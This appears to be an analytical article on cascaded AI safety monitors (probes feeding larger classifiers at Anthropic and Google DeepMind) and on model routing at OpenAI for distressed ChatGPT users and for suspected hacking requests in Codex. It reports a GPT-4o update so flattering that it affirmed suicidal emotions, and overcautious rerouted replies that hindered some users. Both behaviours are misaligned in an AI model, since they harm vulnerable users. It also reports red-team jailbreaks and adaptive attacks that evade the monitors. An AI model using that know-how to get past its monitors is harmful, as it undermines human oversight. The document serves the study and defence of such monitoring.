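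*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade within a single probe. The monitor computes the linear score first and stops if the resulting probability is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise it adds terms that multiply activations together, which can capture combinations that a weighted sum misses. The cascade performed about as well as computing every term for every request, and on average it used only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

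### Choosing the cases for the larger classifier

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* as the first work to combine activation probes with language-model monitors in a cascade. They wanted to detect any conversation in which a model's output could have serious consequences, which includes conversations about medical or investment advice as well as misuse. The probe read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six quite different datasets.

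The probe's mean AUROC was above 0.91. But when McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither was good enough to use alone when false alarms directly affect users. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly warns that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

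The probe was more useful as a first filter. The cascade ranked all conversations by the probe's score, sent those closest to the median to a larger monitor, and averaged the two scores for those conversations. Sending 40% of the cases to a monitor built from an 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as sending all of them. Across monitors, the cascade typically matched the larger model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. It did not improve on the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B itself with suitable instructions.

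The median rule suited these tests because half of the conversations in each dataset were high-stakes, so the uncertain cases fell in the middle of the ranking. In live traffic, perhaps one request in ten thousand is harmful, so the median request is harmless. A service that copied the rule would use its larger monitor on requests that hardly need checking. To check the uncertain cases instead, it would have to place the band much higher in the ranking.

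Uncertainty has another weakness as a guide, which *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured on two of Meta's Llama Guard safety classifiers, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The small classifier had an F1 score of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases caught, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Someone who knew the right answers would score 0.81 by using the large classifier only on the 5.09% of cases where it was right and the small one was wrong. This beats using the large classifier alone because it keeps the cases that only the small one gets right.

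SafeRoute tries to predict when the small classifier will be wrong and the large one right. Lee and colleagues labelled each training example 1 if this happened and 0 otherwise, then trained a small network to predict the label from the small classifier's activations. On average over six datasets, the network identified the cases worth deferring with an F1 score of 0.50, against 0.35 for a rule that deferred whenever the small classifier was uncertain. Recalibrating the small classifier's probabilities while keeping the same cut-off for uncertainty lowered the rule's score to between 0.17 and 0.29. Lee and colleagues explain that even perfectly calibrated probabilities from the small classifier don't show whether the large one would be right.

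SafeRoute only partly solves this. It roughly matched the large classifier's accuracy with less delay, but missed most of the improvement that routing with hindsight would have given. On one dataset, the uncertainty rule picked cases better. Also giving the router the large classifier's activations improved its accuracy, but made the system slower than running the large classifier on every case.

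### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its misuse classifiers on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method. In that system, one classifier checked the request and another checked the reply, each in isolation, and testers later found ways to exploit the separation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed the system's replacement in three steps, using rules that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

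They began by replacing the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request as the model writes it. This was more robust but used 50% more computing. Next they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checked everything and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The production system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model that is answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, also scores the exchange. The final score is

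0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score,

with both scores taken before conversion to a probability. Suppose the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 2, or 88%, and the classifier gives it −4, or 2%. The combined score is −0.7, or 33%. An ordinary cascade would discard the probe's score once the classifier had run.

The probe has to score an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, standard training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave most of the weight in training to the tokens that already scored as most harmful, so that a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the training loss. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens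 to keep one odd token from triggering an alarm. Each change reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together reduced it most.

To test each version, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

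| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

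An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system exposed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards and draws detailed answers to all eight questions.

The counts are too small to rank the last two systems. If the probe had added no robustness, 198,000 queries would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. At the last generation's rate, they would have turned up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat queries as independent attempts, but attackers build on what they have learned. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the protected model between campaigns. Red-teamers in the reward programme had found no universal jailbreak for the previous cascade either, but experts outside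 the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The evidence on compute is much stronger. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, running the first on every exchange uses an average of 0.33 units, and running the second on 10% of exchanges adds 0.10. The first classifier therefore accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total, which is the figure Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. With the cascade in place, most of the remaining compute went to screening harmless traffic.

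A probe does that screening with almost no extra computing. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the computing required falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction, which again matches the paper. The headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four systems. Relative to the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of that reduction came from newer models and faster software, which had already cut the larger classifier's computing to a third. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

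The production system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, while running in "shadow" mode, in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% refusal rate in its 2025 paper. But when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built their own version of the last-generation system, it refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that figure is only about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than either of the systems it replaced.

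Even a flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 flags per million queries. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of those flags would be wrong. That may be tolerable for a filter on weapons questions, where each wrong flag withholds one answer, but it makes a flag weak evidence about the person who sent the query.

### Why a probe and a text classifier do better together

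Averaging two classifiers' scores helps mainly when they make different mistakes, because one can then outweigh the other's error. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested several pairs on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The probe alone let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and nearly as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest share of successful attacks, well below either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

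This may be because the probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the other text classifier's did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. The text classifiers are separate models that process the conversation from scratch, while the probe uses the activations of a larger model that is working out how to answer. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, and a second classifier can correct that kind of mistake.

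A cascade can also benefit when its classifiers make different mistakes, even if it doesn't combine their scores. In some 2025 tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a weak filter followed by their strongest classifier did slightly better than that classifier alone. They think the filter cleared many harmless requests that the strongest classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones that it would have caught.

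Both results come from fixed collections of attacks. In the 2026 comparison, the researchers also chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every combination look better than it is. The effect is probably slight, because weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally did almost as well as the best weighting.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal states. Anthropic's tests don't isolate this effect. McKenzie and colleagues cite research in which targeted attacks defeated probes, though the attackers often had access to the model's internals.

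### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the request, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer and also monitors the reply. These requests are hard to detect because a defender asking how a known break-in worked may use nearly the same words as an attacker. The findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini, but the paper gives no figures from the deployed system.

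To compare detectors, the researchers combined error rates on several test sets into a weighted average. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests. An operator who considers a missed attack worse than that many false alarms would need different weights, and might choose a different probe.

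| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Attacks missed in adaptive test | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
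| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 13.42% | 0.2% | 33.87% | 2.21% |

Parts of the paper describe the best probes as more accurate than the language models, but in this table Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe trained only on short inputs. The selected probe does beat the smaller Flash Lite, whose error is 3.71%. The published weighted errors also don't match the stated weight of 5 for missed attacks, but they do match the individual error rates with a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%, which would widen Flash's lead.

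The probe comes close to the language models' accuracy and is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

### Long inputs and adaptive attacks

The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, then tested them on requests buried in large amounts of computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Because of this shift to longer inputs, the probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. A more complex probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily still missed 88%, because it spread its weights over so many tokens that the harmful ones had little effect on the result.

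The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest as its score. A harmful passage therefore scores about the same however much code surrounds it. The probe missed only 3% of the attacks.

Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, since a longer input has more chances to produce a false alarm. If each window had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token request would produce one 0.1% of the time and a million-token request 63% of the time. The running average that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had proposed showed a similar problem. It missed fewer long attacks than the selected probe but flagged 14% of the harmless long inputs and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Another of the new designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

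Training on long inputs also works. A probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly better than the selected probe's 2.64%, but cost 22 times as much to train. The selected probe's design achieved most of the same improvement without that expense. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) takes another approach to unfamiliar requests. It adds a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and reads the activations at the end of the instruction. Its tests used only benchmarks that were not in the probe's training data, though all were chat-style.

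None of the Gemini detectors was reliable against adaptive attacks, which a language model had written to get past a monitor. An automated judge checked that each attack still drew a harmful answer. The selected probe's design had nearly solved the problem of long inputs but helped little here, missing 42% of attacks compared with 48% for the simple linear probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. The running-average probe missed only 14%, but it flags so much harmless traffic that a service could hardly use it. These figures are for a single attempt at each request, and a real attacker can try again.

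### When consulting the larger model raises error

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade's weighted error was lowest when it sent about 8% of requests to Flash, and was then lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the share for the same setting as about 3%, and the paper puts the cost at roughly 2% of running Flash on every request. The cost would normally be close to the share of requests sent to Flash, so the 2% figure fits either share only if those requests were shorter than average.

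Beyond that point, consulting Flash more often made the results worse, because Flash is more accurate overall but its advantage is concentrated in the cases where the probe is unsure. Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 requests have probe scores between the two thresholds, and that the probe would get 24 of these wrong and Flash 8. On the other 920, where the probe's scores are decisive, the probe would get 9 wrong and Flash 18.

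| Requests sent to Flash | Errors on the 80 unsure cases | Errors on the other 920 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| The 80 unsure cases | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| All 1,000 | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Deferring the 80 unsure cases removes 16 errors, and deferring the rest adds 9. The real detectors differ in the same way on some kinds of request. Flash flagged 14% of the short, harmless cybersecurity questions and the selected probe flagged 7%, so sending Flash such questions after the probe has cleared them creates false alarms. The best rule in deferral theory would also stop after the unsure cases, even if Flash were free.

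It is uncertain how much the cascade improves on its parts. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Repeating this process would select a different version with a different error, which is the main reason the error bars for the probes and cascades are wide. Most of the settings they compared have overlapping 95% intervals. They also found the cascade's best setting by comparing results on the test data, which makes the cascade look somewhat better than it would on new requests.

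The best share of requests to defer to Flash also depends on which kinds of requests a service receives. Flash missed half as many of the adaptive attacks as the selected probe did, so a service facing many of them would gain from sending it more requests. But widening the band between the thresholds helps only with attacks that receive intermediate scores from the probe. If an attack scores as low as everyday traffic, the operator can send it to Flash only by reducing the lower threshold until most harmless requests go there too, which gives up the savings that justified the probe.

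## ChatGPT's routing of distressed users to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing ChatGPT users who seemed to be in distress to a different model. Unlike the cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, this routing changes which model answers, so the second model has to reply better to someone in crisis.

### How the routing came about

OpenAI announced the change while it was under pressure. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT had played a role in his death, according to Gulfshore Business' *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls*. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). In spring 2025, an update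 to GPT-4o, an older model that many users had grown attached to, made it so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, even suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update, The Decoder reported.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT's existing router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected".

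OpenAI chose reasoning models because it trains them with "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to think through written safety rules before it answers. The company said its tests showed that these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. Its announcement linked to test results but quoted no figures.

People in crisis usually aren't trying to trick the model, so following guidelines consistently matters more for them than resisting manipulation, as long as the guidelines describe a good reply. But the claims about both qualities are about reasoning models in general. Under deferral theory, what matters is whether the second model does better on the particular messages the router sends it, and the announcement offered no comparison on conversations with distressed people.

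### What users found

On 27 September, users discovered the switching in technical data that ChatGPT sends to the browser with each answer. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports that the data identified the model that had actually replied. For some messages, this was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed the test the next day in a statement that Willison reproduced, but he referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress.

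With message-by-message switching, the safety model may answer when someone chatting with GPT-4o mentions feeling lonely, and GPT-4o may take over again when the next message is about dinner. This limits a false alarm to one answer, but it can also return a person in crisis to the original model as soon as one message sounds calm. How often that happens depends on how much of the earlier conversation is used to detect distress. OpenAI said that its general router uses conversation context, but its announcements don't describe the distress classifier, its threshold or its error rates.

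Users also found that ChatGPT routed some prompts to a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini". The Decoder reported that this model seemed to handle prompts that might be requests for something illegal. But according to Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back*, Tibor Blaho, who reverse-engineers AI products, found that ChatGPT could route talk of depression, sadness or loneliness to either model.

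### From a reasoning model to a retrained one

Within weeks, OpenAI changed which model received these conversations. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, to recognise distress better, calm the conversation and point people to crisis services. OpenAI wrote that Instant now performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions, so the router would send them to Instant, which replies sooner. The new rule covered people who had selected a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, the setting that lets the router choose the model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats this rule.

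A month earlier, OpenAI had justified the routing by the time reasoning models spend thinking. If Instant could catch up through retraining, then training a model for these conversations can make it as safe as longer reasoning does. OpenAI gave no scores for GPT-5 Thinking with its claim that Instant had caught up, so outsiders can't check that the two models were equal. The episode does show that a ranking of models by safety can quickly go out of date.

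The new destination also reduced the router's effect. Instant would often have answered people on GPT-5 Auto anyway, so for them the rule mainly kept emotional messages away from the slower model. The rule had more effect for people who had picked an older model such as GPT-4o.

OpenAI may later have sent distressed users to models other than Instant. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users complained that they had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 but received answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", a small reasoning model. Either OpenAI had again changed the model it used for distressed users, or a different rule had rerouted those messages.

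### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI counted a response as failing if it did not fully comply with its own written description of good behaviour.

| Area | Share of messages | Fall in failing responses, live traffic | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings | Compliance in automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
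|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The automated tests measure the retrained model without the router. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of Instant on the same test sets. OpenAI had built the mental health and emotional reliance sets around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which lowered the August scores, so almost any different model would have scored somewhat higher. The gains were smaller on self-harm sets that OpenAI already used in August. The share of acceptable answers rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for prompts about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for prompts about instructions. The retrained model gave slightly more false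 answers on a test of factual questions, 52% against 49%.

The clinicians' ratings come closer to measuring the effect of routing, because they compare the new model with one that people were using when the router switched them. They cover about 1,800 responses. Even after a 39% reduction, the new model gave 61% as many undesired responses to severe symptoms as GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as undesired is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI also chose the conversations for their difficulty, and they may differ considerably from the messages that the router flags.

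The live-traffic figures are harder to attribute. OpenAI credits the reductions for severe symptoms and emotional reliance to the GPT-5 update, and the reduction for suicide and self-harm to the improved model together with "additional safeguards". The same post lists rerouting from other models to safer ones among OpenAI's recent measures, along with crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. The self-harm figure may include some effect of the router, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

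### A comparison that would isolate the router

To isolate the router's effect, OpenAI would have to keep both models fixed and compare their replies to the same flagged messages. For each message, the system could generate one reply from the model the user chose and one from the more careful model, and show the user only the second. Clinicians could then rate both replies without knowing which model wrote which. They would also need a sample of unflagged messages to estimate how many distressed users the router misses.

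Ratings of text can't show whether the switch itself upsets people, for example because a familiar tone suddenly changes. OpenAI could study that by comparing how conversations continue after messages that scored just above the threshold and just below it. These messages are nearly alike, but only those above the threshold trigger a switch. The result would apply only to borderline cases, not to acute crises, which should score much higher.

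Some invented failure rates illustrate why it matters to separate routing from retraining. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose the model the user chose would reply badly to 20% of these messages, the model the router switches to would reply badly to 10%, and the router catches 450 of the 500.

| Measure | Bad replies to the 450 caught | Bad replies to the 50 missed | Total |
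|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Routing only | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Retraining the chosen model to match the destination | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Retraining does slightly better here because it also covers the messages the router misses. Adding the router to a retrained model would prevent no further bad replies. Routing is still useful when the company can't or won't retrain an older model, and it can take effect sooner than retraining.

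### Objections and OpenAI's replies

ChatGPT did not tell users when it switched models. Turley said it would name the active model when asked, but that helps only users who already suspect a switch. Even then, the question is a new message, so the default model may be back by the time they ask. OpenAI had announced the routing weeks earlier, but Lex pointed out that the announcement described acute distress, not emotional topics in general. Lex also argued that delivering a different model from the one selected could count as deceptive under Australian consumer law. This is a user's legal opinion, and Lex's analysis cites no court ruling that supports it. Users later described "retried with" labels, which would have made some switches visible.

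Paying adults objected to losing a choice they thought they had bought. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Lex cited a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "treat our adult users like adults". In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber reported being unable to lock a chat to GPT-4o. According to dev.ua, OpenAI said that users could not disable the routing because it was part of its safety measures, and that the company was learning from real-world use. On Reddit, users asked for an opt-out for paying customers, and OpenAI replied only that it had "a lot of feedback to work on".

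Overruling a user's choice of model for their own protection needs a stronger justification than doing so to protect others. The case for it is reasonable in an acute crisis, when a person may be unable to choose a model carefully. The people most attached to GPT-4o would also have been the most likely to use an opt-out, and the clinicians' ratings suggest that GPT-4o served people in crisis worse. The case is much weaker for someone who is merely sad or affectionate. False alarms can also do more than irritate people. Some neurodivergent users told OpenAI that overcautious replies and lost context had made ChatGPT harder to use for organising their thoughts and managing daily life.

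There is good evidence that the router flagged ordinary emotion. Lex examined 48 interactions and found that "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used Lex's name for ChatGPT, went to the safety model. Reddit users reported being switched too, after venting about work or describing fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Lex's interactions show that the router switched models for messages with no sign of distress, but 48 interactions from one user are too few to establish Lex's broader conclusion that any emotional or personal phrasing triggers it.

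OpenAI did not dispute this. By Turley's wording, an emotional topic was enough to trigger a switch, so many of these switches may have been intended. In a footnote to its October results, on detecting such rare conversations, OpenAI also wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe ones.

"Some" may be an understatement, because the three areas in OpenAI's results make up at most 0.09% of messages. If the router's detector had the error rates in the earlier example, only about 8% of the messages it switched would belong to any of these areas. Switching the other messages does little damage if the new model's replies are as good as the ones they replace, but the complaints suggest that for many users they were not.

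### What remained in late 2026

When OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models in December 2025, it also stopped sending their messages that showed signs of distress to specialised models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. This fits the idea that retraining can replace routing, but OpenAI had other reasons to cut back. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, which was expensive, and a source told WIRED that slow answers had reduced daily use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for the day of the change mention only the end of automatic switching "for reasoning".

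Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still used it every day. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 on the same day. Many of the users who complained had been trying to keep these models, and retiring them also removed much of the reason for routing people away from older models.

OpenAI has since put more effort into the models themselves. Starting with GPT-5.1, it added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a separate model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. The notes let ChatGPT connect a harmless-looking question with something the user wrote in another conversation. The model that answers receives this risk signal and can adjust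 its reply without handing the conversation to another model.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are percentage points, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so errors in them could affect later replies. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred.

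Since May 2026, OpenAI has also let users name a "Trusted Contact" to support them in a crisis, but the feature is optional and may be hard for someone already in crisis to set up, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

Outsiders now have a better way to compare the models that distressed users might be routed to. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Researchers can run it on any two models, but they can't use it to test the distress router without access to the messages it flags. It is also unclear whether the router is still running. OpenAI removed a passage on safety switching from its help page in October 2026, but the passage never specified distress, so its removal doesn't show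 whether distress routing has ended.

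## OpenAI's rerouting of suspected hacking requests to a weaker model

In February 2026, OpenAI began switching models to give some users of Codex less help, whereas ChatGPT switches models for people in distress to a model meant to give a better answer. Codex is a coding agent that reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands on their computer. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI presented a new model for Codex and warned that it might automatically route requests with "elevated cyber risk" to GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model.

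### Why OpenAI added a fallback model

OpenAI rates the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" for cybersecurity if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model without safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High, although the company had no definitive evidence that it belonged there. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to reach the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High ability.

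Rerouting reduces misuse only if the fallback model gives an attacker less help, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the fallback model, on attacks against simulated networks. Of the 11 scenarios with results for both, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 and GPT-5.2 Thinking completed 7. OpenAI's published pass rates of 80% and 47% exaggerate the gap because the 47% counts four scenarios without a result as failures.

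In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, the fallback model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex. It succeeded in 100% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in 80% of its attempts to find and exploit software flaws, compared with 72%. Both models scored 53% at evading detection. Irregular ran the models with different supporting software, so the comparison is inexact, but it gives some reason to doubt that the fallback model was much less useful to an attacker.

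In OpenAI's tests, the fallback model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, followed the company's cybersecurity policy slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did. Rerouting therefore probably did not send attackers to a model more likely to comply with prohibited requests.

How much rerouting hurt honest developers depended on the kind of work they were doing. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex's 56.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, GPT-5.2 scored 62.2% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%.

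### The steps before a reroute

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse requests for harmful actions, such as stealing passwords or writing malware to use on other people's systems. Much security work is "dual-use", meaning that defenders and attackers both need it. The model was supposed to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests but leave out the most dangerous details for high-risk ones, such as requests for complex methods of breaking into a system. But the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

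A two-stage monitor checked prompts, replies and the model's tool use. First, a fast classifier decided whether the text was about cybersecurity. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such text. Then a reasoning model called the safety reasoner judged whether the text was harmful, high-risk dual-use or neither. OpenAI used the results to reroute some high-risk traffic, record strikes against accounts and choose cases for human review. Because the classifier tested only for topic, nearly all legitimate security work also went to the safety reasoner.

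OpenAI published results for the safety reasoner on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled.

| Text checked | Harmful or high-risk cases caught | Missed | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 22.2% | 37.1% |
| Model replies | 88.8% | 11.2% | 24.1% |

About three in four flagged replies were in fact allowed. OpenAI had chosen hard examples, including attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline dual-use cases, so these error rates don't apply to everyday traffic. Everyday traffic has fewer borderline cases, which should make flags more reliable, but harmful requests are also rare, which makes flags less reliable.

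Red-teamers also found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours and, in another 2,151 hours, 132 confirmed cases that the safety reasoner should have blocked. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a single message that drew forbidden answers on about 78% of a set of hacking tasks, with up to 200 tries per task. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that if testers found six universal jailbreaks, many more must exist, and that OpenAI was relying on inconvenience to stop skilled attackers. OpenAI called the effort required "high" and noted that anyone who got past the monitor could still be detected through their account's activity.

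The last step is identity verification. Security professionals can verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to get more help with dual-use work. People who often made high-risk dual-use requests had to verify theirs to keep the model's advanced abilities. Verification adds information that no classifier can get from the request, but its value depends on how reliable the vetting is. The remaining risks OpenAI lists include failures by its identity-checking vendor and banned users who return under new names.

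### Developers moved to GPT-5.2 without notice

On the afternoon of 12 February, a week after the launch, a paying subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower and its answers felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, the subscriber described turning on Codex's detailed logs and finding that GPT-5.2 had written the reply. Codex later switched models again, even though the subscriber had verified their identity.

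OpenAI had disclosed the rerouting in its launch post and warned that it might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted its classifiers. But Codex did not notify users when their requests were rerouted. A developer less familiar with the newer model might have blamed a slow server or accepted the poorer code.

The explanations of what went wrong come from users. Some wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag people for cyber abuse, and that the company seemed to have fixed it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user relayed instructions to verify one's identity to regain access, along with a promise of notices in every version of Codex. Verification is a strange remedy for a bug because the wrongly flagged users have to correct the error themselves. OpenAI's documentation of its cybersecurity checks does not include the number of people affected.

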